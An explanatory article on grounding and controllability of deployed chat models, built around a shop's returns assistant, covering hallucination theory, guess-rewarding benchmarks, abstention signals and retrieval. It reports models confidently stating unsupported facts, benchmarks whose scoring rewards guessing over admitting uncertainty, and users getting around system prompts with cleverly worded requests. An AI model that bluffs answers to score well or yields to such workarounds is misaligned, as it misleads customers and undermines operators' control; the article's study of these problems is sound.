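# Grounding and Controllability of Chat Models' Answers in Deployment

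## What grounding and controllability mean for a chat model

A chat model is a computer program that replies to written messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such programs familiar, and many organisations have since deployed them for customers, patients and staff. An organisation that builds a product on a model is called the operator. The operator often did not make the model, but it writes the model's standing instructions and is responsible for its output.

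How far an operator can rely on a chat model's text depends largely on two properties, grounding and controllability. An answer is grounded when an identified source supports every factual claim in it. Controllability is how reliably the people who deploy or use a model can determine the content, scope, form and manner of its answers. Neither property is built in, because of how a model produces text.

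To illustrate both properties, suppose a customer tells the support assistant on a shop's website that he bought headphones 40 days ago, has opened the box, and wants to return them. The shop's written policy allows returns within 30 days.

### How a chat model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. In *LaMDA*, the paper on Google's dialogue models of that name, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report a list of 32,000 tokens, which they used to split 1.56 trillion words of training text into 2.81 trillion tokens. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that marks the end.

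Wu, Galley and colleagues (2020), in *A Controllable Model of Grounded Response Generation*, write this as a formula. For an input S made up of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the probability of a response R made up of tokens r₁ to rₘ is

$$p(R\mid S)=\prod_{k=1}^{m+1}p(r_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_n,r_1,\dots,r_{k-1})$$

where the last factor belongs to the end token. Each factor depends on the tokens to its left and on nothing else. The product has no term for a source, and none for whether the sentence is true.

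A chat model usually picks each token partly by chance. Suppose an answer so far reads "We accept opened headphones back within", and the model gives "30" a probability of 0.6, "14" a probability of 0.2 and "60" a probability of 0.1, while other tokens share the rest. Greedy decoding always picks "30". Sampling picks each token in proportion to its probability, so about four in ten customers would get a different token, and the rest of the sentence would read just as smoothly. Before fine-tuning, LaMDA sampled 16 candidate responses, choosing each token from the 40 most probable, and kept the candidate that scored best on likelihood and length.

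The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and training changes the weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. It does this in the same way for false sentences as for true ones. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can state after training without being given a document, and it ends at the date when text collection stopped.

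Post-training then turns this text predictor into something that answers questions. Detlef Nauck, who led AI research at the British telecoms company BT, described this stage for ChatGPT in an interview with Tarran (2023), *ChatGPT can hold a conversation, but lacks knowledge representation*. People wrote questions with good answers, and the model trained on those. Next they marked the best of several answers from the model, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. Further training then rewarded or penalised the chat model's replies according to the reward model. This makes the chat model much more likely to answer helpfully and follow instructions, but does not guarantee that it will.

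Everything the model takes into account for one answer must fit in its context window, the stretch of tokens it can process at once. The window holds the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's messages, along with the conversation so far and any documents the operator's software has added. The shop's system prompt might be "Reply politely, in at most two sentences, and only about this shop's orders and returns." In the formula, these words are additional w's. They make a short, polite reply more probable but do not reduce the probability of a long or rude one to zero. Nauck observed in early 2023 that ChatGPT already ran with a good deal of hidden opening text of this kind, and that users could get around it with cleverly worded requests.

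Many current assistants write out reasoning or search the web before they answer. The reasoning and search results are added to the context as tokens, and the model then generates the answer by the same procedure. An operator who wants a guarantee about the answers has to add software around the model.

### Grounding, factuality and faithfulness

Researchers long measured grounding loosely, often by checking whether the expected answer appeared somewhere in the response. Lee, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, set a stricter standard. On their definition a model truly grounds its response in the documents it receives when it uses all the knowledge in them that the question requires, and adds none from anywhere else, its own weights included. Their unit is the atomic fact, a short sentence with one piece of information in it. "Napoleon is a French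 general" splits into two, that Napoleon is French and that he is a general. Let C be the context, C_G the atomic facts in it that the question requires, P the response and P_A the atomic facts in the response. The two conditions are then

$$\forall k\in C_G:\ k\in P \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall k\in P_A:\ k\in C$$

where membership means that the text conveys the fact, in whatever words.

Most real responses satisfy this only in part, so Lee and colleagues score them. Recall is the share of required facts that the response contains, precision is the share of the response's facts that the context contains, and the final score, F1, is their harmonic mean. For example, a policy passage might read "We accept opened headphones back within 30 days", where the two required facts are that the shop takes opened headphones back and that the limit is 30 days. The answer "We accept opened headphones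 back within 30 days and refund the postage" contains both facts and a third that the passage doesn't support. Recall is 1, precision is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. A check that only looked for "30 days" would have passed this answer despite the unsupported claim about postage.

The demand for completeness goes beyond requiring support for every claim. Lee and colleagues defend it with the example of a personnel department that questions a model about candidates' résumés. One response undersells a candidate by leaving out a qualification, and another oversells him by adding something from the model's weights. The shop has the same problem. The policy fully supports the answer "We accept opened headphones back", but that answer would badly mislead a customer on day 40.

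Lee and colleagues tested whether 25 models answered from a supplied passage or from their weights. Annotators rewrote well-known facts in Wikipedia passages so that an answer from the weights would contradict the passage. Even on unaltered passages with no distracting material, the best grounding score among the twelve models in the main comparison was 65.7 out of 100, for a version of GPT-3.5. Those models are long superseded, so the more useful result is that a high rate of correct answers did not ensure a high grounding score.

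A claim can be supported by a source and still be false. Factuality is an answer's agreement with the world, and faithfulness is its agreement with the documents the model received. For example, if a shop's current policy allows 30 days but its files still include an old page with a 14-day limit, an answer that repeats the old limit is faithful to that page but factually wrong.

| Document the model received | Limit in the answer | Factual? | Faithful? |
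|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (30 days) | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Old page (14 days) | 14 days | No | Yes |
| Old page (14 days) | 30 days | Yes | No |
| Current policy (30 days) | 60 days | No | No |

The customer in the third row would have no complaint, because the figure is right. But it came from somewhere other than the document, so the operator has no reason to expect the right figure next time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives a clearer example. A model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true but departs from the passage, and whether it is an error depends on what the user wanted.

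In the second row, the error comes from the shop's files. Thoppilan and colleagues note more generally that grounding in known sources does not guarantee accuracy, though it lets a reader judge a claim by the reliability of its source. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, aimed for the more limited goal of faithfulness to documents that people already trust, because no available control or training objective ensured that a dialogue model was truthful. It seems right for an operator to divide the work in the same way, with the model sticking to the documents and the operator keeping them correct.

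Failures of either kind are commonly called hallucinations, meaning plausible statements by a model that are false or that its stated source does not support. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, uses the word in roughly this sense, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. Rashkin and colleagues instead count any information that the source documents neither state nor imply, even if it is true. Because definitions differ, hallucination rates from different papers are often not comparable.

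### What there is to control

Control can apply to an answer's content (what it asserts or recommends), scope (which topics it takes up or declines), form (length, layout and language) and manner (tone). Operators also want consistency, so that the same question gets the same answer each time. Sampling works directly against this, and so does rewording. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do*, an early press summary of the product's limits, noted that answers could vary widely with small differences in phrasing.

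The shop's assistant can fail on grounding, on controllability, or on both. Under the system prompt above, a good reply would be: "I'm sorry, but our returns policy allows 30 days for opened headphones. At 40 days we can't take them back." A second reply is polite, short and on topic, but ungrounded because the 60 days have no source: "Good news: we accept opened headphones back within 60 days. You still have time to return yours." A third has support for every factual claim, but is uncontrolled because it breaks the instructions on length and courtesy: "No. Our returns policy gives you 30 days for opened headphones. You took 40. Read the terms next time." A fourth fails on both, since it gives the unsupported 60 days and recommends a competitor: "Sure, you have 60 days! Honestly, though, I'd skip our headphones. The shop across the road sells better ones for less."

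The line between the two faults depends on the instructions. If the shop adds "State only what the returns policy contains", the 60-day answer also breaks an instruction. *HalluScan* (2026) lists "instruction hallucination", a failure to meet explicit constraints in the prompt, as a third kind of hallucination alongside the factual and faithfulness kinds. The separate names are still useful because the remedies differ, and giving the model the returns policy does not make its answers more polite.

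For a formal definition, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, turn to control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. They treat a conversation as such a system. It begins from an opening prompt x₀; at each turn someone supplies an input u from a set U of possible inputs; the model generates text; and a fixed rule turns that text into a measurement y, for instance its length. The outcomes reachable by turn t are

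$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,U,t)=\{\tilde y \mid \exists\, u_0,\dots,u_{t-1}\in U \text{ such that } y_t=\tilde y\}$$

and the model is controllable on a set of outcomes if, at some turn, exactly that set is reachable from every opening prompt. They name calibration as a further assumption behind existing methods, meaning that the output follows directly from the control input.

Suppose a shop wants its chat assistant to reply in two sentences. Reachability means that, for a given customer's opening message, some instruction produces a two-sentence reply. Controllability means that such an instruction exists for every opening message. The shop needs more than that, because it has to write a single system prompt before it knows what customers will ask, and that prompt has to work nearly every time.

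Cheng and colleagues also work out how much testing would show that an outcome is out of reach. With N possible outcomes, a tolerated error δ, and a threshold p below which an outcome counts as negligible, the number of independent samples from one opening prompt must be at least

$$m \ge \max\!\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

For ten outcomes, with δ and p both at 0.05, the bound is 104 sampled conversations. It requires no knowledge of the model's internals. In tests of the method on current language and image models, controllability was "surprisingly fragile" and depended heavily on the model and the task.

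Controllability also depends on how exact the demand is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, set targets at three levels: what to express, how to express it, and a precise wording. In one series, the target moves from autonomy in general, to autonomy shown through self-directed choice, to the use of the word "self-authored". On three small open models, they compared plain prompting with methods that alter the numbers inside the model as it runs. Those methods mostly failed at the third level; on Google's Gemma-2-9B, the score for one of them fell from 2.76 to 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 4. Prompting stayed around 3 at every level. This is fairly good news for operators, who usually rely on prompting, though each test targeted one trait at a time and a real system prompt specifies many.

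### How the concern arose

Before large language models, commercial assistants ran on hand-written rules. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Conversational AI with Grounded Text Generation*, describe tools sold by Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others, in which a designer specified each state of a conversation and the response to it. This made the bots controllable, but they failed when conversations left the planned paths. Text-generating models could handle unplanned conversations but were hard to control. Gao and colleagues give the example of a bot that schedules a meeting. It agrees fluently to two o'clock but has no connection to a calendar, so no meeting would have been booked. When asked to choose between two and five, it answers "Okay." They argue that more data and bigger models would not fix this, and that designers must always be able to know why a bot responds as it does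 and to override it by rule. They propose combining a language model with databases and business rules.

In the same year, Wu and colleagues combined grounding and control in one experiment, which they described as the first to do so in response generation. They argued that grounding alone tends to produce accurate but vague replies, while control alone produces specific replies with wrong facts. They trained GPT-2, a small model, on Reddit discussions of web pages and gave it both the relevant sentences from the page and a few phrases that the reply should contain. Human judges compared its replies with those of a model given only the phrases and found a modest gain in consistency with the page. They rated the grounded replies more consistent in 37.6% of cases and less consistent in 31.0%, with the rest tied.

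Rashkin and colleagues used controllability to improve grounding. Their training data came from conversations in which one person could consult Wikipedia, but many of the responses were chat rather than reports of the evidence. 44% were in the first person, and an automatic classifier judged that the evidence implied only 23%. So they labelled each training response by how closely it kept to the evidence, then always gave the model the most faithful label when generating responses. With the model T5, on topics seen in training, the share of responses that the classifier judged to follow from the evidence rose from 45.1% to 89.0%. Redrawing responses until one passed the checks raised it to 94.0%. These figures overstate the benefit, because the same kind of check was used to steer the responses and to score them. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on human raters,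 who also judged the controlled responses more faithful.

With LaMDA, groundedness became one of the main measures of a large dialogue model. Thoppilan and colleagues took the responses that make claims about the external world and defined groundedness as the share of them that authoritative external sources can support. This is looser than the definition of Lee and colleagues, because the model need not have been given the source. One of LaMDA's first drafts shows why a measure is needed. It named the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne as an inspiration for Miró, but Miró was active until the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. After being trained to look claims up, the model reached 73.2% groundedness, and 65% of the responses that needed a citation had one. Crowdworkers with the same search tools still did far better.

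ChatGPT then exposed the wider public to the problem. *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 23 data sets and found that it produced unsupported statements from its parametric memory because it had no external knowledge base to consult. *GPTEval* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such tests, notes that Bang and colleagues also found that specialised systems still beat ChatGPT at completing tasks in dialogue and at conversation based on documents. People in industry had the same worry. Nauck told Tarran that a contact centre needed a much smaller model, restricted in what it could say and built on carefully curated knowledge of a single domain. *ChatGPT is shaking up the status quo* (Chen, 2023) listed hallucination and lack of controllability among the reasons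 not to trust such models with fully automated support. Chen's company sold support bots with extra layers of control and so had a commercial interest in this argument, but it matched the researchers' findings. In September 2023, Braunschweiler (2023) presented tests of ChatGPT on questions about social services that could be answered from documents, at a Prague workshop with "Controllability in the era of Interactive Assistants" in its title.

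### Why deployment raises the stakes

Someone who drafts an email with a chat model reads the draft before sending it and catches some of the errors. A support assistant's answer goes straight to the customer, who is asking because he does not know the policy. Nauck thought the models of early 2023 were useful mainly to experts who could judge whether an answer was correct, which a shop's customers usually can't do.

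Scale also matters. If the assistant answers 5,000 people a day and misstates the policy to one in a hundred, fifty customers a day get a wrong answer under the shop's name. Human clerks make mistakes too, but different clerks make different ones. The assistant can repeat the same mistake with many customers because they all deal with the same weights and system prompt. Responsibility is also concentrated in the shop, since the customer has dealt with no one else, and disputes over who bears the cost of such errors have already reached the courts.

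Testing before deployment has limited value because it can miss rare faults. A fault that occurs at random in one run out of a hundred has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a hundred trial runs.

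## Why a model states things it has no source for

In November 2025 four researchers asked three popular chat models what "PGGB" stands for. It stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the replies included any form of "I don't know".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) opens with this example and explains it in two parts. Pretraining produces a model that makes up some facts even if every sentence in the training text is true. The tests that developers use to compare models then reward guessing, which works against later attempts to stop the model from making up facts. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The argument first appeared in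 a September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in which three models all failed to give the title or year of Kalai's dissertation.

The paper studies errors, meaning plausible but false statements. Correct guesses aren't errors but are still ungrounded, so for a model that answers from its weights alone, a minimum error rate is also a minimum rate of ungrounded claims.

### From generating statements to judging them

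Kalai and colleagues begin their argument by comparing generating only valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. They show how to use any language model to make these judgements, and a model that judges badly must also generate errors. This connection is useful because learning theory, the mathematical study of what programs can learn from examples, already explains when such judgements fail.

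Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts V and errors E. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors, and the model generates text with its own distribution p̂. The "is it valid?" test draws half its examples from p and half at random from E, with every error equally likely. The model counts as judging a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Write err_iiv for the share of the test that it misjudges, and err for the probability that a text it generates is an error. Then

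$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=|\hat p(T)-p(T)|$$

where T is the set of texts above the threshold. The error rate in generation is at least about twice the error rate in judgement, less two corrections.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the misjudged texts are errors that the model accepts. All errors share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it, while the model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates these accepted errors at least twice as often as they occur in the test.

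Below the threshold, the misjudged texts are valid ones that the model rejects. They are half as common in the test as in the training text, so doubling their share of the test gives the share of training text below the threshold. The share of the model's own output below the threshold is nearly the same, and δ is the difference between the two. Little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, which adds up to at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

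Suppose the training text gives a person's birthday, but the model has no information about it and assigns a probability of 1/365 to every day of the year. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and every date falls just below it. The model rejects the true date along with the false ones and misjudges half the test. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound on the error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

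The bound does not constrain a model that always replies "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues count that reply as valid, so this model makes no errors. All of its output lies above the threshold and none of the training text does, so δ equals 1 and the bound falls below zero.

Pretraining tends to reduce such a large δ. One way to adjust a model is to multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by some factor, then rescale all the probabilities so that they total 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the training loss with respect to that factor when the factor is 1. If δ is not zero, some small change in the factor would make the model predict the training text better, and further training should find that improvement. A small δ is a weak form of calibration in the statistical sense. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days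 when she gives a 70% chance of rain.

### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays don't. For facts of this sort Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific result. They assume that each question c has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of every other answer, and that the training text sometimes answers and sometimes abstains. The singleton rate sr is the share of the N training examples that contain the only answer to their question anywhere in the data. With a probability of at least 99%,

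$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c. The 2 appears because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and an abstention. The third term allows for chance in which examples reached the training data, and δ again measures miscalibration.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Corrections lower this bound, and they are larger when there is less data. With perfect calibration, the bound is 18.9% for a billion training examples and 7.7% for a million, and it disappears for ten thousand.

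The unavoidable errors in this result concern facts that the model never saw, not facts it saw once and forgot. Counting the singletons gives an estimate of how many such unseen facts there are, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Removing an example from the training data removes the answer to its question exactly when the example is a singleton. So if a fifth of the examples are singletons, about a fifth of new questions of the same kind will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

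Better memory would not prevent errors on questions whose answers were not in the training data. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) constructs a calibrated model that remembers every answer in its training data. For unseen questions, the model abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the example with a billion birthdays, its error rate is at most about 20%, so the lower bound could not be raised much. The proof of the lower bound relies on the fact that training reveals nothing about the unseen answers. They can therefore be treated as if they were drawn after training, so the model's judgements about them can be no better than chance.

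Models make far fewer errors on facts that recur in the training data. Country capitals, for example, appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

Book and article references do not fit this pattern. Publications tend to be listed in many places, such as authors' pages and other papers' reference lists, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They also prove a minimum error rate for poor models, using as an example the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. A trigram model has no basis for choosing between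 "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the pronoun that decides it comes earlier in the sentence. If both cases are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

### What the theorems leave open

Kalai and colleagues make assumptions that favour the model. They assume that the training data contain no errors, and that the data include example questions and answers drawn in the same way as the questions the model will face. They concede that the second assumption is unrealistic, but expect even more errors where it does not hold. They also assume that each fact can be worded in only one way.

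Calibration is the assumption that matters most for deployed assistants, because it describes a model after pretraining, and post-training can undo it. Kalai and colleagues say that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in their sense, because it should abstain where the training text would have stated a fact. The theorems therefore explain why the problem exists when post-training begins, but they do not show that a chat model must hallucinate or establish how much of the problem post-training can remove.

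*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes its analysis as also covering models that search and retrieve documents. The general bound may well extend to them, but the result about singletons is much less relevant once the answer is in the context window. If the shop's returns policy is there, the time limit is no longer an unseen fact, and the remaining risk is that the model's answer departs from the policy.

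*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, points to a limitation of Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, which the *Nature* paper builds on. The 2024 framework has no notion of truth apart from the training source. If a model learns from Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The framework also has no prompts. The *Nature* paper adds prompts and abstentions, and its set of valid texts can include true statements that are absent from the training source, so the objection about truth applies less to it. But it still classifies every text as either valid or false, which is a crude fit for a long answer with one doubtful detail.

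### How a model registers that it does not know

Post-training can teach a model to abstain selectively only if something inside the model distinguishes familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. Researchers have found internal signals that do this. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's open Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers down into many features, each active for a fairly specific kind of input. On prompts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, some features were active when the model could recall facts about the subject, and others when it could not.

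Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features while the model ran. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the chat model decline questions about subjects it knew. Strengthening the "known" signal made it invent details about unfamiliar subjects instead of declining. They had found the features in the base model, before chat training, and concluded that chat training had repurposed an existing mechanism.

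Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, features that lead to a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. It declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but claimed that he plays chess after the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features.

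The same work traced an error that arose without any interference. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, though the model could not recall any of his papers. The evidence comes from a small number of chosen prompts on one model, so it doesn't show how often hallucinations arise this way. But it does suggest a risk for operators. A model may recognise a well-known shop's name without having any record of its returns policy, and that recognition could be enough to produce a confident answer.

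### Why tests reward guessing

If a model has some internal signal of what it does not know, developers should be able to train it to abstain more. Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers have had little reason to do so, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Under that scoring, abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores 0.

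Penalties for errors change this. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering has an expected score of q − L(1 − q). That is better than abstaining when

$$q-L(1-q)>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{L}{1+L}=t$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold t is 0 and every guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 75% and 90%. Giving credit of t for each abstention and none for an error creates the same incentive.

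The choice of scoring rule reverses the ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which a certain Mexican politician was vice president. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if a wrong answer lost as much credit as a correct one earned, it would score −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

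Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses models to grade replies to real user chats out of ten. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" could still score only 3 or 4 because it does not help the user, while an otherwise fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6. Separate tests for hallucination exist, but developers care more about the main leaderboards. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that adding a few such tests is not enough while those leaderboards "keep rewarding lucky guesses".

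The proposed remedy is an open rubric, in which each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. The model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams. When GPT-5-mini was told that only correct answers would earn credit, it almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. GPT-5-mini's low score in the ordinary test was therefore partly due to caution.

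Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests that omit one resemble everyday use more closely. The right penalty for an error also varies. They note that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than misstating a lift's load limit. An operator is better placed than a user to set a threshold, because it knows how harmful its own errors are and can put the threshold in the system prompt, though the model may not follow it.

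Wei Xing, an academic at the University of Sheffield, raised a commercial objection to the preprint in *The Conversation* in September 2025. He argued that if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, many users would switch to a more confident-sounding product, so changing the benchmarks would not change the developers' incentives. His argument seems plausible for a general consumer product but is weaker for a shop, which may lose more from a false promise about refunds than from passing the customer to a clerk.

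### Checking an answer by asking twice

Kalai and colleagues used a simple method for reducing hallucination to test whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such methods. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the software returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

The method works because guesses tend to vary. Suppose the shop's model, without access to the policy, gives 30 days in 60% of its attempts, 14 days in 20%, and 60 and 45 days in 10% each. Two attempts both give the correct 30 days 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and they agree on the same wrong number only 6% of the time (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01). The check cuts wrong answers from 40% to 6%, but it also loses two fifths of the correct ones. It offers little protection against a consistent mistake. If the model gives 14 days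 in 90% of its attempts, that wrong answer passes the check 81% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues applied the check to SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. The first two columns of results below come from questions with no stated rubric. Each model's share of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its score at a penalty of 1. The last column gives scores when the question stated that penalty.

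| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, but under the stated penalty it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

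Most of that benefit comes from the penalty, whether or not the model is told about it. When the graders applied a penalty of 1 without telling the model, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, almost as high as when the rubric was stated. Stating the rubric matters more when errors carry no penalty, because a model given the rubric can then follow the best strategy, which is to always guess. Abstaining is pointless in that condition, so the software instead asked the model to pick the better of its two answers. This modified check slightly improved accuracy for all four models. The experiment shows that stated rubrics can remove the conflict between accuracy and caution if developers adapt the method to the rubric.

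Stating a high penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered. An operator who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" should expect some effect but can't rely on the model to hold to the 90% threshold.

### Knowledge and abstention in current models

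A newer benchmark, AA-Omniscience, deducts 1 point for each wrong answer to a factual question. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. At the launch, the firm made much the same argument about incentives as Kalai and colleagues, and reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

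The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Models answer without tools, which means that the test measures parametric knowledge and not performance with web search. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Write C, I, P and A for the percentages of questions in these four groups. The three main measures are then

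$$\text{accuracy}=C,\qquad \text{net score}=C-I,\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{I}{I+P+A}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It does not directly measure what share of all the model's answers are wrong.

In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it didn't answer 21% of the questions correctly, its hallucination rate was 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the rate could be from 51% to 63%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

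Results for the previous model, Claude Fable 5.1, on the original questions confirm the method. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its accuracy as 67.2% and its hallucination rate as 72.6%. It therefore answered 23.8% of all questions wrongly (72.6% of the 32.8% it did not get right), which implies a net score of 43.4. The score published on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 43.

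The two rankings differ partly because accuracy depends on how much a model knows, while the hallucination rate depends on what it does when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis (2026) observed a strong relationship between accuracy and size among models with public weights. A model doesn't have to be large to abstain, however. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 8%. A low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

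A hypothetical cautious model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 2 wrongly, and declines 58. Its hallucination rate is about 3% (2 of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly), but its net score is only 38. Fable 5.2 gives 39 more correct answers and ten more wrong ones per 100 questions. If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, Fable 5.2 is clearly the better choice. If a wrong answer loses 9 points instead, the cautious model would score 22 and Fable 5.2 would score −29.

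A model can also become more knowledgeable and less willing to abstain at the same time. Fable 5.1 answered 1.8 percentage points more questions correctly than Fable 5. Its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, which works out to about 1.8 points more wrong answers, so its net score stayed level. Anthropic found a similar change between two related models. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 also tended to answer more often when uncertain, and that its hallucination rate had risen to 50%.

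Leaderboards have begun to change in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis now includes the benchmark in its main index of model intelligence, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination, so wrong guesses lower a model's score in a prominent ranking. But an operator can't choose a model from the index or the net score alone, because both fix the penalty for an error in advance. The shop would need to set its own penalty and test the models on questions its customers ask.

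## How retrieval finds documents for an answer

A model's training data may not include a shop's returns policy, or may include only an outdated version. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses both problems. Software searches the shop's own documents for passages relevant to the question and places them in the context window before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name. A recent review, *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), describes it as the default for companies whose assistants answer questions about documents the model never trained on.

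A full system has seven steps. The first three happen in advance, and the rest happen each time a customer writes. Simple systems leave out rewriting and reranking.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Documents | Passages |
| Embedding | Passages | A vector for each passage |
| Indexing | Vectors | A structure that finds nearby vectors quickly |
| Rewriting | The conversation so far | A self-contained question |
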